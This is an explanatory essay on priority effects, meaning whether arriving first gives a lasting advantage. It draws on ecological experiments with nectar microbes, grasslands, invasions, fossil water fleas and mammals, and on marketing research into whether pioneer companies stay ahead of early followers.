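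Van Steijn and colleagues think this may be because legumes can get nitrogen from the air with the help of bacteria. A grass that arrives first can use up the nitrogen in the soil, but a late legume has another supply. This would also fit the finding that late legumes did worse when the early plant was another legume, since an early legume could also keep growing on nitrogen from the air and shade the late one. The researchers did not test these explanations directly.

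A late plant escaped some of the harm of arriving late only if its species grew faster than the early one, with larger leaves and a greater ability to take up resources. If the two species were similar, or the early one was faster, the late plant hardly grew. A model based on the difference in growth strategy explained about 35% of the variation in how much late plants suffered, while a similar model explained only 17% when the seedlings started together. The three-week delay therefore made the differences between species more important.

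These rankings probably depend on the conditions. The pots held rich soil and received plenty of water, which favours fast-growing plants, and van Steijn and colleagues expect that other species would do better in poor, dry soil. They also had only one pot for each pair of species in each order of arrival, so the averages across many pairs are more reliable than the result for any one pair. After thirteen weeks, the head start had made the early plants dominant, but the late plants had generally survived, though badly stunted.

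### How a latecomer can adapt

The beetles, bee bacteria and grassland plants had little or no time to evolve, but microbes in nectar evolve fast enough for researchers to watch a species adapt to arriving late. *Wide-ranging consequences of priority effects governed by an overarching factor* describes such an experiment on a yeast and the bacterium that suppresses it by making nectar acidic.

Callie Chappell and colleagues first checked that acidity was responsible. They used small tubes of artificial nectar as flowers and introduced the yeast and the bacterium two days apart. After five days, about as long as a real flower lasts, whichever species arrived second had grown poorly. The researchers then grew the yeast without any bacteria in nectar acidified to a pH of 3. A small population grew badly, but a large one did not. Acid therefore holds back yeast that has just arrived, but not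 yeast that has had time to multiply. The bacterium grows equally well in acidic nectar, so the yeast must keep it out some other way, probably by using up the amino acids.

The field survey covered 1,152 flowers at 12 sites in California, and either bacteria or yeasts tended to dominate each flower. Neither climate nor the distance between plants explained the pattern. At two sites, the researchers measured the acidity of 576 flowers, and the values clustered around pH 7.8, 5.5 and 2.6. Earlier experiments had produced similar values in nectar with no microbes, with yeast and with bacteria, respectively. This evidence is indirect because nobody saw which microbe reached each flower first.

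A single flower dies too soon for the yeast to adapt to acid. But hummingbirds carry yeast from flower to flower throughout the season, so its descendants may encounter bacteria many times. To imitate this, Chappell and colleagues moved yeast to new nectar 30 times over 60 days. Four separate populations always went into ordinary nectar, four into nectar with added acid, and four into nectar in which bacteria had grown before the researchers filtered them out.

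By the end, yeast from both kinds of acidic nectar grew better among established bacteria than its ancestors did, while yeast from ordinary nectar had not improved. Because added acid was enough to produce this resistance, the bacteria seem to keep yeast out mainly through acidity. The researchers also found genetic changes in the yeast but could not tell which ones made it more resistant.

The yeast strains that became more resistant tended to grow slightly worse alone in non-acidic nectar, although the statistical evidence for this was borderline. If the trade-off is real, yeast that is good at overcoming early bacteria is at a disadvantage in flowers that bacteria have not reached. Chappell and colleagues suggest that this could help both species survive in the same region, but they call the idea highly speculative.

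The experiment probably exaggerates how quickly yeast would adapt in nature. The researchers chose the most vulnerable of three strains, which had the most room to improve. They also exposed it to acid every time, whereas in the wild it would reach some flowers before the bacteria did. Most importantly, the bacteria were absent while the yeast adapted, so they could not evolve in response. In later tests, the researchers imitated early and late arrival by giving one species a thousand times as many cells as the other, instead of introducing them at different times.

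Still, the result shows how a latecomer can overcome an advantage that would defeat it in any single contest. The bacteria relied mainly on one defence, and each new flower gave the yeast another chance to adapt to it. If all the nectar had been in one place and the bacteria had filled it first, few yeast cells would have been left to adapt.

### Why almost every plant experiment finds an effect

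The earlier review by Zou and Rudolf showed that many experiments end within a generation. Most of the 268 studies they reviewed also provide little evidence about how long a head start has to be. Of these, 46 did not vary arrival times and instead used differences in starting numbers or something similar. Only 58 of the others tested a range of arrival times, as the beetle experiment did. The rest compared categories such as early, late and simultaneous, which cannot show whether the advantage grows gradually with the length of the head start or appears suddenly once the lead passes a threshold.

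In *Priority effects and ecological restoration*, Weidlich, Nelson and colleagues reviewed 43 experiments that compared planting or sowing species at the same time with doing so at different times. They found "some sort of priority effect" in 42. However, 24 of the experiments (56%) lasted less than a year, 30 (70%) concerned temperate grasslands, and 18 used a head start shorter than a month.

The one exception was an Australian experiment on coastal dune plants. Mason and colleagues (2013) gave different groups of native plants a head start, but an invasive species established itself whichever group came first. They concluded that the native plants had not used up enough resources to stop an invader that needed less than the natives did. This agrees with Fukami's argument that early arrival matters only if the first species changes conditions enough to affect the next.

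The way Weidlich and colleagues searched for papers may have inflated the success rate of 42 out of 43. They looked for English-language papers that contained the phrase "priority effect" or "priority effects" together with a word beginning with "plant". Researchers who find that the order of planting matters have a good reason to use this phrase, but those who find no difference may describe their work as a study of sowing dates or competition, and the search would miss it. The reviewers left out related terms such as "facilitation" and "seed bank" because they wanted experiments that directly manipulated the order of arrival. As they acknowledge, this also excluded many tropical studies in which early trees help later ones to grow.

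"Some sort of priority effect" is also an easy standard to meet, because an experimenter might measure height, leaf area, root weight, the number of species and several other things. If arrival order affected none of ten independent measurements, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one would look significant at the usual 5% level.

The standard does not require that arriving first be an advantage, either. *Growth and Competition of the Tropical Invader Chromolaena odorata*, a recent experiment, found that this tropical weed grew worse when it arrived after native plants. But arriving before them generally made it no taller or heavier than arriving at the same time. The exception was when the weed was rare among many native plants and the soil had no added nitrogen. A reviewer could still correctly count this result as a priority effect. Van Steijn and colleagues measured only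 how much late plants lost, not how much early plants gained.

Publication bias may have kept other negative results from being published. Researchers are more likely to submit a study that finds an effect, and journals are more likely to publish it. *Publication bias impacts on effect size, statistical power* (Yang, Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues, 2023) examined 87 meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of many earlier ones) in ecology and evolutionary biology. Of 50 average effects that were originally statistically significant, 33 were no longer significant after the researchers corrected for signs of bias.

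Yang and colleagues also estimated that a typical study in these fields had a 23% chance of detecting a real effect, or 15% after the correction. If arrival order mattered in all 43 plant experiments, and each tested one outcome with a 23% chance of detecting an effect, about ten would have found one, but 42 did. Either priority effects among plants are much larger than the effects ecologists usually study, or the experimenters had several chances to find an effect, or many negative results are missing.

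All three are probably true to some extent. The effects do seem to be large. A loss of more than 70% of a plant's weight is easy to detect with a few pots, and publication bias could hardly create such a large difference within an experiment that tested 15 species in every combination. But experimental conditions may also make the effects larger than they would be in nature. *A test of priority effect persistence in semi-natural grasslands* notes that priority effects in controlled experiments are "usually surprisingly strong" and suggests that ideal growing conditions and short durations are the likely reasons.

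A review with a broader search also found a large effect, but left more doubt about how general it is. In *Meta-analysis identifies native priority as a mechanism that supports the restoration*, Halassy, Batáry and colleagues (2023) looked for experiments on invasive plants using terms such as "arrival order" and "priority" as well as words for sowing and planting. Across 29 results from 11 publications, giving native plants a head start reduced the growth or establishment of invaders by more than 60% compared with sowing both at the same time. Their tests found no significant publication bias, but such tests can easily miss it with so few studies. They also complained that researchers often do not publish data that show no significant effect.

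When Halassy and colleagues looked at field experiments separately, the benefit of a head start was no longer statistically significant. The same was true of experiments that lasted more than six months. The advantage may be weaker outdoors and fade with time. But the differences between field and greenhouse experiments, and between long and short ones, were not significant either, so there may have been too few results to tell. Fewer than three of the 29 results came from experiments that lasted more than a year.

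## How long early arrival matters in grasslands, invasions and the fossil record

Most plant experiments find that the order of arrival matters, but few last more than one growing season, and the longer ones have mixed results. Young, Stuble and colleagues (2017) found 27 experiments on planting order in their literature search for *Using priority effects to manipulate competitive relationships in restoration*. Three of the seven that lasted more than one growing season found no significant effect, compared with two of the 20 shorter ones. The numbers are small, but Young and colleagues had reason to ask whether early planting prevents a species from losing to its competitors or is "merely delaying it".

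### Grassland trials that lasted four years or more

Most of the long trials come from ecologists who want to restore native grassland. Collinge and Ray (2009, *Transient patterns in the assembly of vernal pool plant communities*) sowed native plants in more than 200 artificial vernal pools in California, adding some species a year before others. Vernal pools are shallow basins that fill with winter rain and dry out by summer. At three other sites in California, Young and colleagues gave native perennial grasses a head start of two weeks or one year over non-native annual grasses. They also tested a one-year head start between native grasses and native wildflowers. Weidlich and colleagues describe a separate eight-year test of grasses against wildflowers, also in California.

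Martin and Wilsey (2012, *Assembly history alters alpha and beta diversity*) sowed native species that emerge early in the year on tallgrass prairie. They added a mixture of 30 other prairie species either at the same time or after the first plants had formed a canopy. Van Steijn, Kardol and colleagues (2026, *Germination speed modulates priority effects*) sowed 20 meadow species at one northern and one southern site in Sweden. Half the species germinate quickly and half slowly, and either group could be sown three weeks before the other.

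| Trial | Head start | Length of trial | What became of the early effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Californian pools | 1 year | 7 years | Gone for most species |
| Eight-year Californian trial, grasses first | 1 year | 6–8 years | Still about twice the cover |
| Eight-year Californian trial, wildflowers first | 1 year | 6–8 years | Gone |
| Three Californian sites, native grasses before foreign ones | 2 weeks | 4 seasons | Smaller, but still clear |
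| Three Californian sites, native grasses before foreign ones | 1 year | 4 seasons | Still more than twice the cover |
| Three Californian sites, wildflowers before grasses | 1 year | 4 seasons | Slightly smaller, but still clear |
| Three Californian sites, grasses before wildflowers | 1 year | 4 seasons | No clear effect at any point |
| Sweden, slow germinators first | 3 weeks | 4 years | Grew at both sites |
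| Northern Sweden, fast germinators first | 3 weeks | 4 years | Gone after the first year |
| Tallgrass prairie | Up to 1 year | 8 years | Still present |

In both tests of grasses against wildflowers, the lasting benefit of going first went to the group that did badly when the two started together. In the eight-year trial, grasses kept the benefit and wildflowers lost it. Sharing a plot with wildflowers from the start cut the grasses' cover (the share of the ground under their leaves) by about 70%, while the wildflowers hardly suffered. Young and colleagues, who used different wildflowers, found that wildflowers kept the benefit and grasses lost it. At their sites, wildflowers that started alongside grasses lost about half their cover, while the grasses lost little.

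The Swedish results fit the same pattern. When both groups started together, the fast germinators took over, so the slow ones had more to gain from a head start. In the field, the slow group germinated only about eight days later on average, so a three-week head start more than made up for the delay. At the northern site, this head start stopped the fast group from dominating. At the southern site, the fast group dominated whichever group started first, although the slow group still did better with a head start.

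A strong competitor may gain little by arriving first but lose a lot by arriving late. In the eight-year trial, wildflowers covered about 33% of the ground whether they started before the grasses or at the same time, but only 11% when they started a year after the grasses.

These comparisons also show that a head start can give a lasting benefit without leading to lasting success. Purple needlegrass, the main native grass in the eight-year trial, declined slightly after the third year even where it had a head start. It kept its advantage because needlegrass without a head start declined much more. By the end, foreign plants covered more than half of the ground in every treatment, well ahead of even the early native grasses.

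### Why some head starts last longer

One likely reason is how long the individual plants live. Young and colleagues point out that foreign annual grasses can outcompete the seedlings of native perennials, but adult perennials suppress the annuals. A short head start can therefore help more perennials reach adulthood, and the survivors then keep their place for years. In the eight-year trial, meadow barley, a short-lived perennial, also did better for three years when it had a head start, but it had almost disappeared from every plot by the end. The researchers suspect that many of the original plants died without replacing themselves. Most plants in vernal pools are annuals that must regrow from seed every year, which may be why their early advantage faded.

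Some of the perennial grasses measured after four years were probably the same plants that sprouted at the start, so even these trials may not show whether an advantage passes from one generation to the next.

The length of the head start matters too. After one season, native grasses with a two-week head start over the foreign annuals covered 33% of the ground, compared with 2% for natives that started at the same time as the annuals. After four seasons the figures were 40% and 24%, so the natives without a head start had made up about half the gap. With a one-year head start, the natives covered 54% of the ground after four seasons, about as much as natives that had no foreign competitors.

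Van Steijn and colleagues sowed half of their species nine times as densely as the rest and found that this had only weak and inconsistent effects on how much the order of arrival mattered. However, germination rates varied so much between species that the difference in seedlings was often much smaller than ninefold.

Conditions at the site can strengthen or weaken a head start. Young and colleagues found the weakest effects at their least productive site, where early plants grew too slowly to use up much of what later ones needed. Stuble (2017) reports that head starts also mattered less in a year of unusually erratic rainfall. A statistical model that had fitted the previous three years well did not fit that year, so even several seasons of data may not reliably predict the next.

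A head start among native plants also stops mattering if a third competitor replaces both the early and the late arrivals. Collinge and Faist (2014), in *Long term trajectories of plant communities in restored California vernal pools*, returned to the pools and found that native plants in general had declined sharply between 2000 and 2013. The losses were typically in pools that were never more than five centimetres deep or had received few seeds at the start. Yet the natives' seeds had survived in the soil, and some plants came back when the researchers changed the water depth or cleared dead leaves.

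The prairie trial is some of the best evidence that arrival order can have lasting effects, though the early natives were not the ones that benefited. When Martin and Wilsey held back most of the native species on land that foreign perennials had dominated, foreign plants took a larger share, presumably because they had more time to re-establish themselves. Plots that received all the native seed in spring became more diverse and had fewer foreign plants. According to Weidlich and colleagues, these differences remained after eight years, even when the researchers added more native seed. Lack of seed was therefore not the only thing limiting the natives in the weedier plots, which is consistent with the two kinds of plot being alternative stable states.

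Some records cover longer periods than these trials, but nobody controlled the order of arrival in them. Ecologists have followed the same plots at Glacier Bay in Alaska since 1916, on land exposed by a retreating glacier. Buma, Bisbing and Krapek (2017) found that spruce, which usually follows willow, had still not established itself where willow dominated. Willow may be keeping the spruce out, but the plots with willow also had less nitrogen in the soil, and some plots were further from a source of seeds. García-Girón, Lindholm and colleagues (2021), in *Historical contingency via priority effects counteracts environmental change*, used a statistical model to study plants in northern lakes from the 1940s to the 2010s, and concluded that past arrivals had influenced which species lived there decades later. Such a model can show that history helps to predict which species are present, but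 an unmeasured feature of a lake could also favour the same species for decades.

### How newcomers displace residents

Biological invasions are a harder test of the advantage of arriving early, because residents have often been there for thousands of years and newcomers usually start in small numbers. Most species that people carry to a new region never spread widely, but some replace the residents over huge areas.

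Annual grasses from the Mediterranean now dominate much of California's grassland. Adult native perennials can suppress them, so the annuals probably needed help to take over. Ecologists often blame ploughing, livestock and drought for killing the adult perennials. Although the natives were there first, their seedlings then had to compete each season with annuals that germinate faster and so come up before them.

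The model of two species in one habitat shows how disturbance can give newcomers priority. When two species grow equally fast and each limits the other 1.5 times as much as it limits itself, a few newcomers cannot invade a full habitat. But if a fire reduces the residents to 1% of capacity and the newcomers then arrive at 2%, the newcomers will win because they are more numerous, even though neither species has become a better competitor. Stroud and colleagues note that invaders often gain priority this way and can then prevent the natives from returning.

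Another explanation is enemy release. In its native region, a plant is attacked by insects, fungi and other specialised enemies. If its seeds reach another continent without these enemies, it can grow faster, while the residents still face their own. In the example above, residents can keep out only newcomers that grow less than 1.5 times as fast as they do. A plant that grows 1.2 times as fast would fail to invade. If losing its enemies raised this to 1.8 times, it would succeed however long the residents had been there.

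It is hard to show that enemy release caused a particular invasion. A successful invader may have few enemies and still owe its success to something else, such as a disturbance or repeated introductions. Many species that leave their enemies behind still fail to spread, and ecologists have studied the successful ones much more closely. The advantage may also be temporary, because local insects and diseases can adapt to the newcomer.

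Newcomers can also bring diseases that harm established species. People began releasing North American grey squirrels in Britain in the 1870s, and the greys have since replaced native red squirrels in most of England and Wales. Greys compete with reds for food, and many carry squirrelpox, a virus that rarely harms greys but usually kills reds.

### How residents resist

In a prairie experiment described in *Community assembly and invasion*, Fargione, Brown and Tilman (2003) added new species to established plots and found that resident plants mainly held back newcomers that used resources in similar ways. Newcomers also did worse in more diverse plots, perhaps because more varied residents leave fewer resources unused. Weidlich and colleagues describe a seven-year prairie trial in which arriving before an invasive legume, *Lespedeza cuneata*, kept native plants more abundant. Stroud and colleagues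 report that the same legume can suppress native plants when it arrives first.

Established plants can resist latecomers better when nutrients are scarce. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Growth and Competition of the Tropical Invader Chromolaena odorata*, planted this weed with seven native species in 90 garden plots, and in some plots gave either the weed or the natives a 21-day head start. Without fertiliser, weeds that started after the natives weighed 75% to 88% less than weeds that started at the same time. With added nitrogen, they weighed 55% to 74% less. In most plots, late weeds with fertiliser grew about as heavy as unfertilised weeds that had started alongside the natives.

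The late weeds in unfertilised plots also had the least nitrogen in their leaves, which suggests that the natives had used up much of the supply. This mechanism, called niche preemption, works only while the resource is scarce. Adding more, through fertiliser or drift from upwind farms, weakens the residents' defence. However, Wei and colleagues did not measure soil nitrogen, so they regard this explanation as unproven.

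Arriving first rarely made the weed heavier, but it raised the weed's share of total plant weight in nearly every comparison, by 34% to 527%, because the native plants grew less. An early arrival can therefore come to dominate just by holding others back.

The experiment lasted one season in a garden without the weed's usual range of insects and diseases. It shows that established native plants can slow a serious invader, but not whether they could keep it out for years or whether enemy release would have changed the result.

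### Residents that adapt before rivals arrive

A head start can also give a species time to evolve. The first animals to reach a new lake may be poorly suited to its temperature or predators. If they adapt before a second group arrives, the newcomers will face rivals that are more numerous and better suited to the lake. Stroud and colleagues call this evolutionary priority effect monopolization.

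Monopolization may outlast the advantage of being older or larger, because the residents' offspring inherit the adaptations. *Evolutionary dynamics*, a summary of research by Tadashi Fukami's laboratory, reports a theoretical analysis in which rapid evolution preserved strong priority effects that would otherwise have disappeared. It also reports that these effects are particularly strong when the arriving species are poorly adapted to the habitat. A newcomer from a similar lake may already have the right adaptations, in which case the residents gain little from their extra time to evolve.

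Evolution doesn't always favour the residents, as with the nectar yeast that adapted to acid. Monopolization is more likely when newcomers arrive rarely and have nowhere nearby to adapt. Field evidence is limited because researchers would have to track each species' numbers and evolution, often for events that happened long ago.

### Eighteen centuries of water fleas

Fossils can cover far longer periods than any field trial, but they usually record each event only once. Lake Naivasha in Kenya is an exception. Over the past 1,800 years, it has repeatedly shrunk to a salty pond of about one square kilometre inside a crater, then expanded into a freshwater lake more than a hundred times larger. Mergeay, De Meester and colleagues (2011), in *Priority effects and species sorting in a long paleoecological record*, used eggs in the mud to work out which water-flea species were present before and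 after 16 such changes.

When the lake expanded, the species already in the pond had an enormous advantage. Mergeay and colleagues estimate that even the smallest pond held at least five billion water fleas, which could fill the new lake before many others arrived. On the main measure of which species were present, the mixture in the pond accounted for 93% of the variation among the expanded lakes after ten years and 63% after fifty. Fifty years is more than 500 water flea generations, far more generations than any of the grassland trials covered.

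When the lake shrank, the old mixture of species accounted for 80% of the variation after ten years but only 7% after 25. The habitat was smaller and often saltier, with no empty space for the residents to fill. Being there first seems to have helped for much longer when new habitat opened up than when conditions worsened for the residents.

Nobody assigned species to the pond at random, so some unmeasured condition could have favoured the same species before and after an expansion. Mergeay and colleagues reconstructed the lake's depth, saltiness and number of fish. When the lake was large, these three conditions alone explained about 8% of the variation in species, compared with 40% for the earlier mixture of species. This makes an environmental explanation less likely, though the lake surely varied in other ways. The comparison is also based on only about eight changes in each direction.

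Even in water fleas, a long-established species can lose to a strong newcomer. Mergeay and colleagues cite their earlier research on an American water flea that spread through Africa as a single clone and rapidly displaced a closely related native species.

### Mammals after the dinosaurs

The best-known fossil example of early occupants holding others back is on a much larger scale. Mammals lived alongside dinosaurs for well over a hundred million years, and most stayed small. About 66 million years ago, a mass extinction killed all the dinosaurs except birds. Placental mammals and birds then diversified rapidly into ways of life once occupied by the extinct dinosaurs and other reptiles. Palaeontologists call this an incumbency effect, meaning that the established group kept others out until something removed it. If they are right, competition from mammals never displaced the dinosaurs,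 but an outside shock removed them almost at once.

Fossils can establish the order of events. They show that mammals diversified after the dinosaurs disappeared, and the reverse order would count against the theory. They can also show whether the pattern recurs. Stroud and colleagues give the example of ammonoids, shelled relatives of squid, which diversified after an earlier mass extinction into roles that other ammonoids had left vacant. But fossils can't show what would have happened if the dinosaurs had survived, or if they had vanished without the rest of the disaster. The disaster also changed the climate and vegetation and killed many mammals and birds, so the survivors faced a different environment as well as fewer competitors.

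Dinosaurs' head start over mammals was not the only reason mammals stayed small for so long. Mammals' ancestors and their relatives were the dominant large land animals before dinosaurs existed, but they lost that position after earlier extinctions. The first mammals appeared not long after the first dinosaurs.

Mammals still filled a range of ecological roles while dinosaurs were dominant. Some early mammals and their close relatives swam or glided, and one about the size of a badger ate young dinosaurs. Some groups of mammals had also begun to diversify before the extinction. Dinosaurs may have kept mammals from becoming large but not from evolving in other ways, and mammals may also have faced competition from other early mammals.

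The choice of examples is also skewed, because groups that flourished after their rivals disappeared are easier to notice and remember than groups that could have expanded but didn't. Palaeontologists would need to count both to estimate how often incumbents hold others back.

Microbes allow a controlled version of the same test because they can evolve into several forms within an experiment. *Evolutionary dynamics* reports that small differences in arrival time could completely change how much populations diversified. This shows that early occupants can restrict the evolution of later ones. But Stroud and colleagues advise caution in applying results from microbes to mammals, or the reverse, because the two live and reproduce so differently.

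## How often the first company in a market stays ahead

Failed companies are easier to trace than unsuccessful groups in the fossil record, because they leave advertisements, trade articles and directory entries. Even so, most researchers who studied market pioneers in the 1980s looked only at survivors. When others counted the failures too, much of the measured advantage of going first disappeared.

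### The large advantages of the 1980s

Much of the early evidence came from PIMS (Profit Impact of Market Strategies), a database in which someone at each business classified it as a pioneer, an early follower or a late entrant. Robinson and Fornell (1985) used it to study 371 consumer-goods businesses. Pioneers had an average market share of 29%, compared with 17% for early followers and 12% for late entrants. Robinson (1988) found a similar pattern among 1,209 industrial businesses, with shares of 29%, 21% and 15%.

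Glen Urban and colleagues (1986), in *Market Share Rewards to Pioneering Brands*, found a similar pattern in consumer products. They fitted a model to 82 brands in 24 categories and checked its predictions on 47 brands in 12 more. As Robinson, Kalyanaram and Urban (1994), in *First-Mover Advantages from Pioneering New Markets*, point out, the results follow a simple rule if the brands advertise equally and are equally well positioned to appeal to buyers:

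share of the nth brand / share of the first brand ≈ 1/√n

The second brand can expect about 71% of the pioneer's share, and the fourth about half. In a market with four brands, the pioneer would have 36% and the fourth 18%. The advantage seemed to last, since the first and second brands in these categories had been on sale for more than 25 years on average.

A list in the trade magazine *Advertising Age* made leads look even more durable. Of 25 brands that led their markets in 1923, 19 were still first in 1983 and the rest were in the top five. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *First to Market, First to Fail*, belief in the pioneer's advantage became so strong that some authors suggested announcing products early to claim it.

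The marketing researchers Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, found several problems with this evidence. Both databases covered only surviving businesses or brands, and Urban and colleagues knew of no pioneer in their categories that had failed. Both also relied on one person at each company to describe events that might have happened decades earlier. PIMS counted a business as a pioneer if it was "one of the pioneers", and 52% of the businesses claimed to be.

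In one of the best-known PIMS results, pioneers made up 70% of market leaders. But they also made up about half of all businesses in the data, so a business that called itself a pioneer was only about twice as likely to lead its market as one that didn't.

### How a sample can create an advantage

An invented example shows how such records can make pioneers appear to have an advantage when they have none. Suppose eight markets each have four companies. In every market, one company ends up with 60% of sales, one with 30% and one with 10%, and the fourth fails. The order of entry makes no difference, so two of the eight pioneers finish in each position. Pioneers and followers both have an average share of 25%.

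Decades later, a researcher surveys the companies that still exist. The average market share rises to 33% for both pioneers and followers, and no pioneer appears to have failed. In the two markets where the pioneer no longer exists, the largest company now calls itself the pioneer. In the last row of the table, the leaders of the other markets also call themselves pioneers, as do any surviving real pioneers.

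| Who counts | Average share of "pioneers" | Average share of followers | Markets led by a "pioneer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every company that entered | 25% | 25% | 2 of 8 |
| Survivors only | 33% | 33% | 2 of 8 |
| Survivors, with the leader renamed where the pioneer failed | 40% | 30% | 4 of 8 |
| Survivors, with every leader renamed | 47% | 20% | 8 of 8 |

By the last row, half of the surviving companies count as pioneers, which is close to the 52% in PIMS.

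Leaving out the failures did not favour either group here, because pioneers and followers failed equally often. It would favour pioneers if they failed more often than followers. If half of all pioneers failed and the other half each won 50% of their market, the average pioneer's share would be 25%, but a survey of survivors would give 50%. Glazer (1985) found a real example among Iowa newspapers founded between 1836 and 1976. The first newspaper outlived the second in successful markets, but lasted no longer than the second when unsuccessful markets were included.

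### Golder and Tellis count the failures

To avoid these problems, Golder and Tellis reconstructed the history of about 500 brands in 50 product categories. They used 450 articles and 125 books, and preferred accounts written by independent observers when the category was new. For example, a 1960s magazine described Howard Johnson's, then the world's largest chain of highway restaurants, as a "pioneer in restaurant franchising", a description most people today would guess referred to McDonald's.

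In 14 of the categories, such as soap and flour, the product was generally too old for anyone to identify the first seller, so the main results cover the other 36. Golder and Tellis chose many of these in a way that should have favoured pioneers. Twelve came from the *Advertising Age* list of durable leaders, and seven were categories with a famous supposed pioneer, such as Xerox or Polaroid.

They compared each pioneer with the early leader, meaning the company with the largest share while the category was beginning to grow:

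| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Brand no longer sold in the category | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still leading the category | 11% | 53% |

Early leaders entered an average of 13 years after pioneers, or five years in categories that began after the Second World War. Their average market share was 28%, close to the 29% that PIMS reported for pioneers. Golder and Tellis suspected that some early leaders had described themselves as pioneers in the earlier surveys. Pioneers that survived had an average share of 19%, so failures explained about half of the gap between Golder and Tellis's figure for all pioneers and the earlier figures.

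The *Advertising Age* list shows that a company can lead a market for 60 years. But Golder and Tellis could trace 12 of the leaders on the list, and only Crisco, a brand of vegetable shortening, had been first in its market. Kodak entered the camera market 49 years after the first company did, and Wrigley started selling chewing gum 21 years after its first rival.

Pioneers usually led at first, when they had few or no competitors. In the 16 categories that began after the war, they typically kept the lead for five years. The average was 12 years because a few pioneers led for much longer. Pioneers were more likely to fail in durable goods such as dishwashers (67%) than in goods people buy repeatedly, such as cereal (28%). Golder and Tellis attribute this to faster technological change in durable goods.

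A pioneer can lose its lead quickly, as Remington Rand did in mainframe computers. It sold its first Univac to the US Census Bureau in 1951, but IBM made its first sale in 1953 and was dominant by 1955.

In disposable nappies, the pioneer had a much longer head start. Golder and Tellis date the first brand, Chux, to 1950, and Procter & Gamble's Pampers to 1961. The gap may have been even longer, because MIT Sloan Management Review cites a 1935 magazine article about Chux's "throw-away diapers". But Chux nappies were expensive and crudely designed, so parents used them mostly when travelling. According to Works in Progress, Procter & Gamble built machines that could make up to 400 nappies a minute, successfully tested a price of 5.5 cents each, and began selling Pampers nationally in 1966. By 1973, disposables accounted for 42% of the American nappy market. Chux gained little from its lead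 of more than a decade because its maker had not used the time to develop a nappy that most families could afford every day.

Of the four pioneers that still led their categories, Golder and Tellis found that only Crisco clearly owed its lead to being first. Coca-Cola originally contained cocaine as well as caffeine, which probably encouraged customers to return. Bell dominated the telephone market only after it settled a patent dispute by agreeing to pay Western Union 20% of its revenue for 17 years. RCA still had the largest share in colour televisions, but the business had since been sold to a French company because it was not profitable enough.

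The comparison of pioneers with early leaders makes waiting look safer than it is. A company counts as a pioneer however badly it does, but it counts as an early leader only if it has already beaten its rivals during the growth phase. The table therefore leaves out all the followers that entered and lost, and someone deciding whether to go first needs to know how often that happened.

### Which company was first

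Robinson and colleagues object that some of these pioneers had hardly entered the market. Golder and Tellis name Trommer's Red Letter as the first light beer, 14 years before Miller Lite, but a small Brooklyn brewer sold it for about six weeks. Robinson and colleagues argue that a company should count as an entrant only if it operates on a large enough scale to compete, since otherwise it has no chance to benefit from being early.

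They also drew the boundaries of several markets more narrowly. Together, these changes turned eight current leaders into pioneers, which raised the number of pioneers that still led from four of the 36 to 12, or from 11% to 33%. Six of the eight show the kinds of argument involved:

| Category | First according to Golder and Tellis | First according to the critics | Critics' reason |
|---|---|---|---|
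| Light beer | Trommer's Red Letter (1961) | Miller Lite (1975) | First sold nationally |
| Disposable nappies | Chux (1950) | Pampers (1966) | First designed and priced for use at home |
| Cameras | Daguerreotype (1839) | Kodak (1888) | First designed mainly for amateurs |
| Chocolate | Whitman's (1842) | Hershey (1903) | First mass-marketed bars for one person |
| Copiers | 3M Thermofax (1950) | Xerox (1959) | First to use plain paper |
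| Sewing machines | Four companies (1849) | Singer (1851) | First that was easy to use at home |

Xerox is the most disputed case. Golder and Tellis quote a 1959 *Business Week* article that described Xerox as entering a field with about 30 manufacturers. Lieberman and Montgomery, in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, reply that Xerox pioneered a different product, the plain-paper copier. Earlier machines needed coated paper, and each copy cost 19 to 25 cents. A Xerox copy cost about five cents, and people began copying things they would never have copied before.

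Robinson and colleagues concede that nobody could have known in 1958 that plain-paper copying would become a market of its own. This is a serious problem for predicting the winner, because the definition of the market depends partly on which product succeeded. Golder and Tellis warn that if researchers divide markets finely enough, they can call every leader the pioneer of its own subcategory, and no evidence could count against the theory.

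The critics are right that six weeks of beer sales in New York are weak evidence about the value of a head start. But all eight changes favoured the pioneer theory. The higher figure of 33% is therefore best read as the success rate of companies that were first with a version many people wanted, which partly reflects having a better product.

### Did followers fail less often?

A failure rate of 47% doesn't show whether waiting would have been safer. William Robinson and Sungwook Min (2002) addressed this by comparing 167 pioneers with 267 early followers in American markets for industrial goods. They found the companies in the *Thomas Register of American Manufacturers*, an annual buying guide, and recorded when each one appeared and disappeared. The markets all began between the 1960s and the 1980s, and early followers typically entered three years after the pioneer.

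After five years, 87% of pioneers and 70% of early followers had survived. After ten years, the figures were 66% and 48%, so pioneers were about 1.4 times as likely as early followers to last a decade.

Much of this difference came from the time pioneers spent without competitors. When Robinson and Min measured pioneers' survival from the year their first rival entered, the gap after ten years fell from 18 percentage points to seven and was no longer statistically significant. Even the seven-point gap is probably slightly too large, because it excludes 13 pioneers that disappeared before any rival entered.

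The study also has its own survivor bias, because Robinson and Min looked only at markets that lasted at least ten years and so missed pioneers whose whole market quickly collapsed. Many of the markets were very narrow, too (the guide lists 128 types of light). The first company to make a new type of light may have been making other lights for decades, which would make being a pioneer much less risky.

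*Order of market entry and survival risk*, a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, found that 184 pioneers in markets based on incremental innovations survived significantly better than 298 early followers, while 55 pioneers in markets for really new products did not survive significantly better than 101 early followers. A real difference would be harder to detect in the smaller sample, but the result gives no reason to expect the usual survival advantage when a product is fundamentally new.

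Other research on survival is just as mixed. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a 1995 review that found no relationship between order of entry and long-term survival, and studies of foreign investors in China in which early entrants faced less risk. They add that a pioneer can disappear without having failed. Many start-ups hope to be bought by a larger company, and one that sells at a high price may have achieved what its founders wanted.

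### Market share and profit

Researchers have most often measured success by market share, because it is the easiest to observe. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 1997 analysis in which Pieter VanderWerf and John Mahon compared the methods of earlier studies. Those that used market share were far more likely to find an advantage for pioneers. When they excluded these studies and those with other questionable features, VanderWerf and Mahon found no evidence of an advantage.

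A company can have a larger market share than its rival and still make less profit. For example, a pioneer that sells $30 million of goods and spends $28 million makes $2 million, while a follower that sells $20 million and spends $17 million makes $3 million.

William Boulding and Markus Christen's *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage* (2003) found in the PIMS data that pioneers were more profitable than later entrants for about the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. Pioneers benefited from higher demand, but on average their higher costs more than offset this benefit. The result held for both consumer and industrial goods, although pioneers with certain protections, such as patents, could stay ahead for longer.

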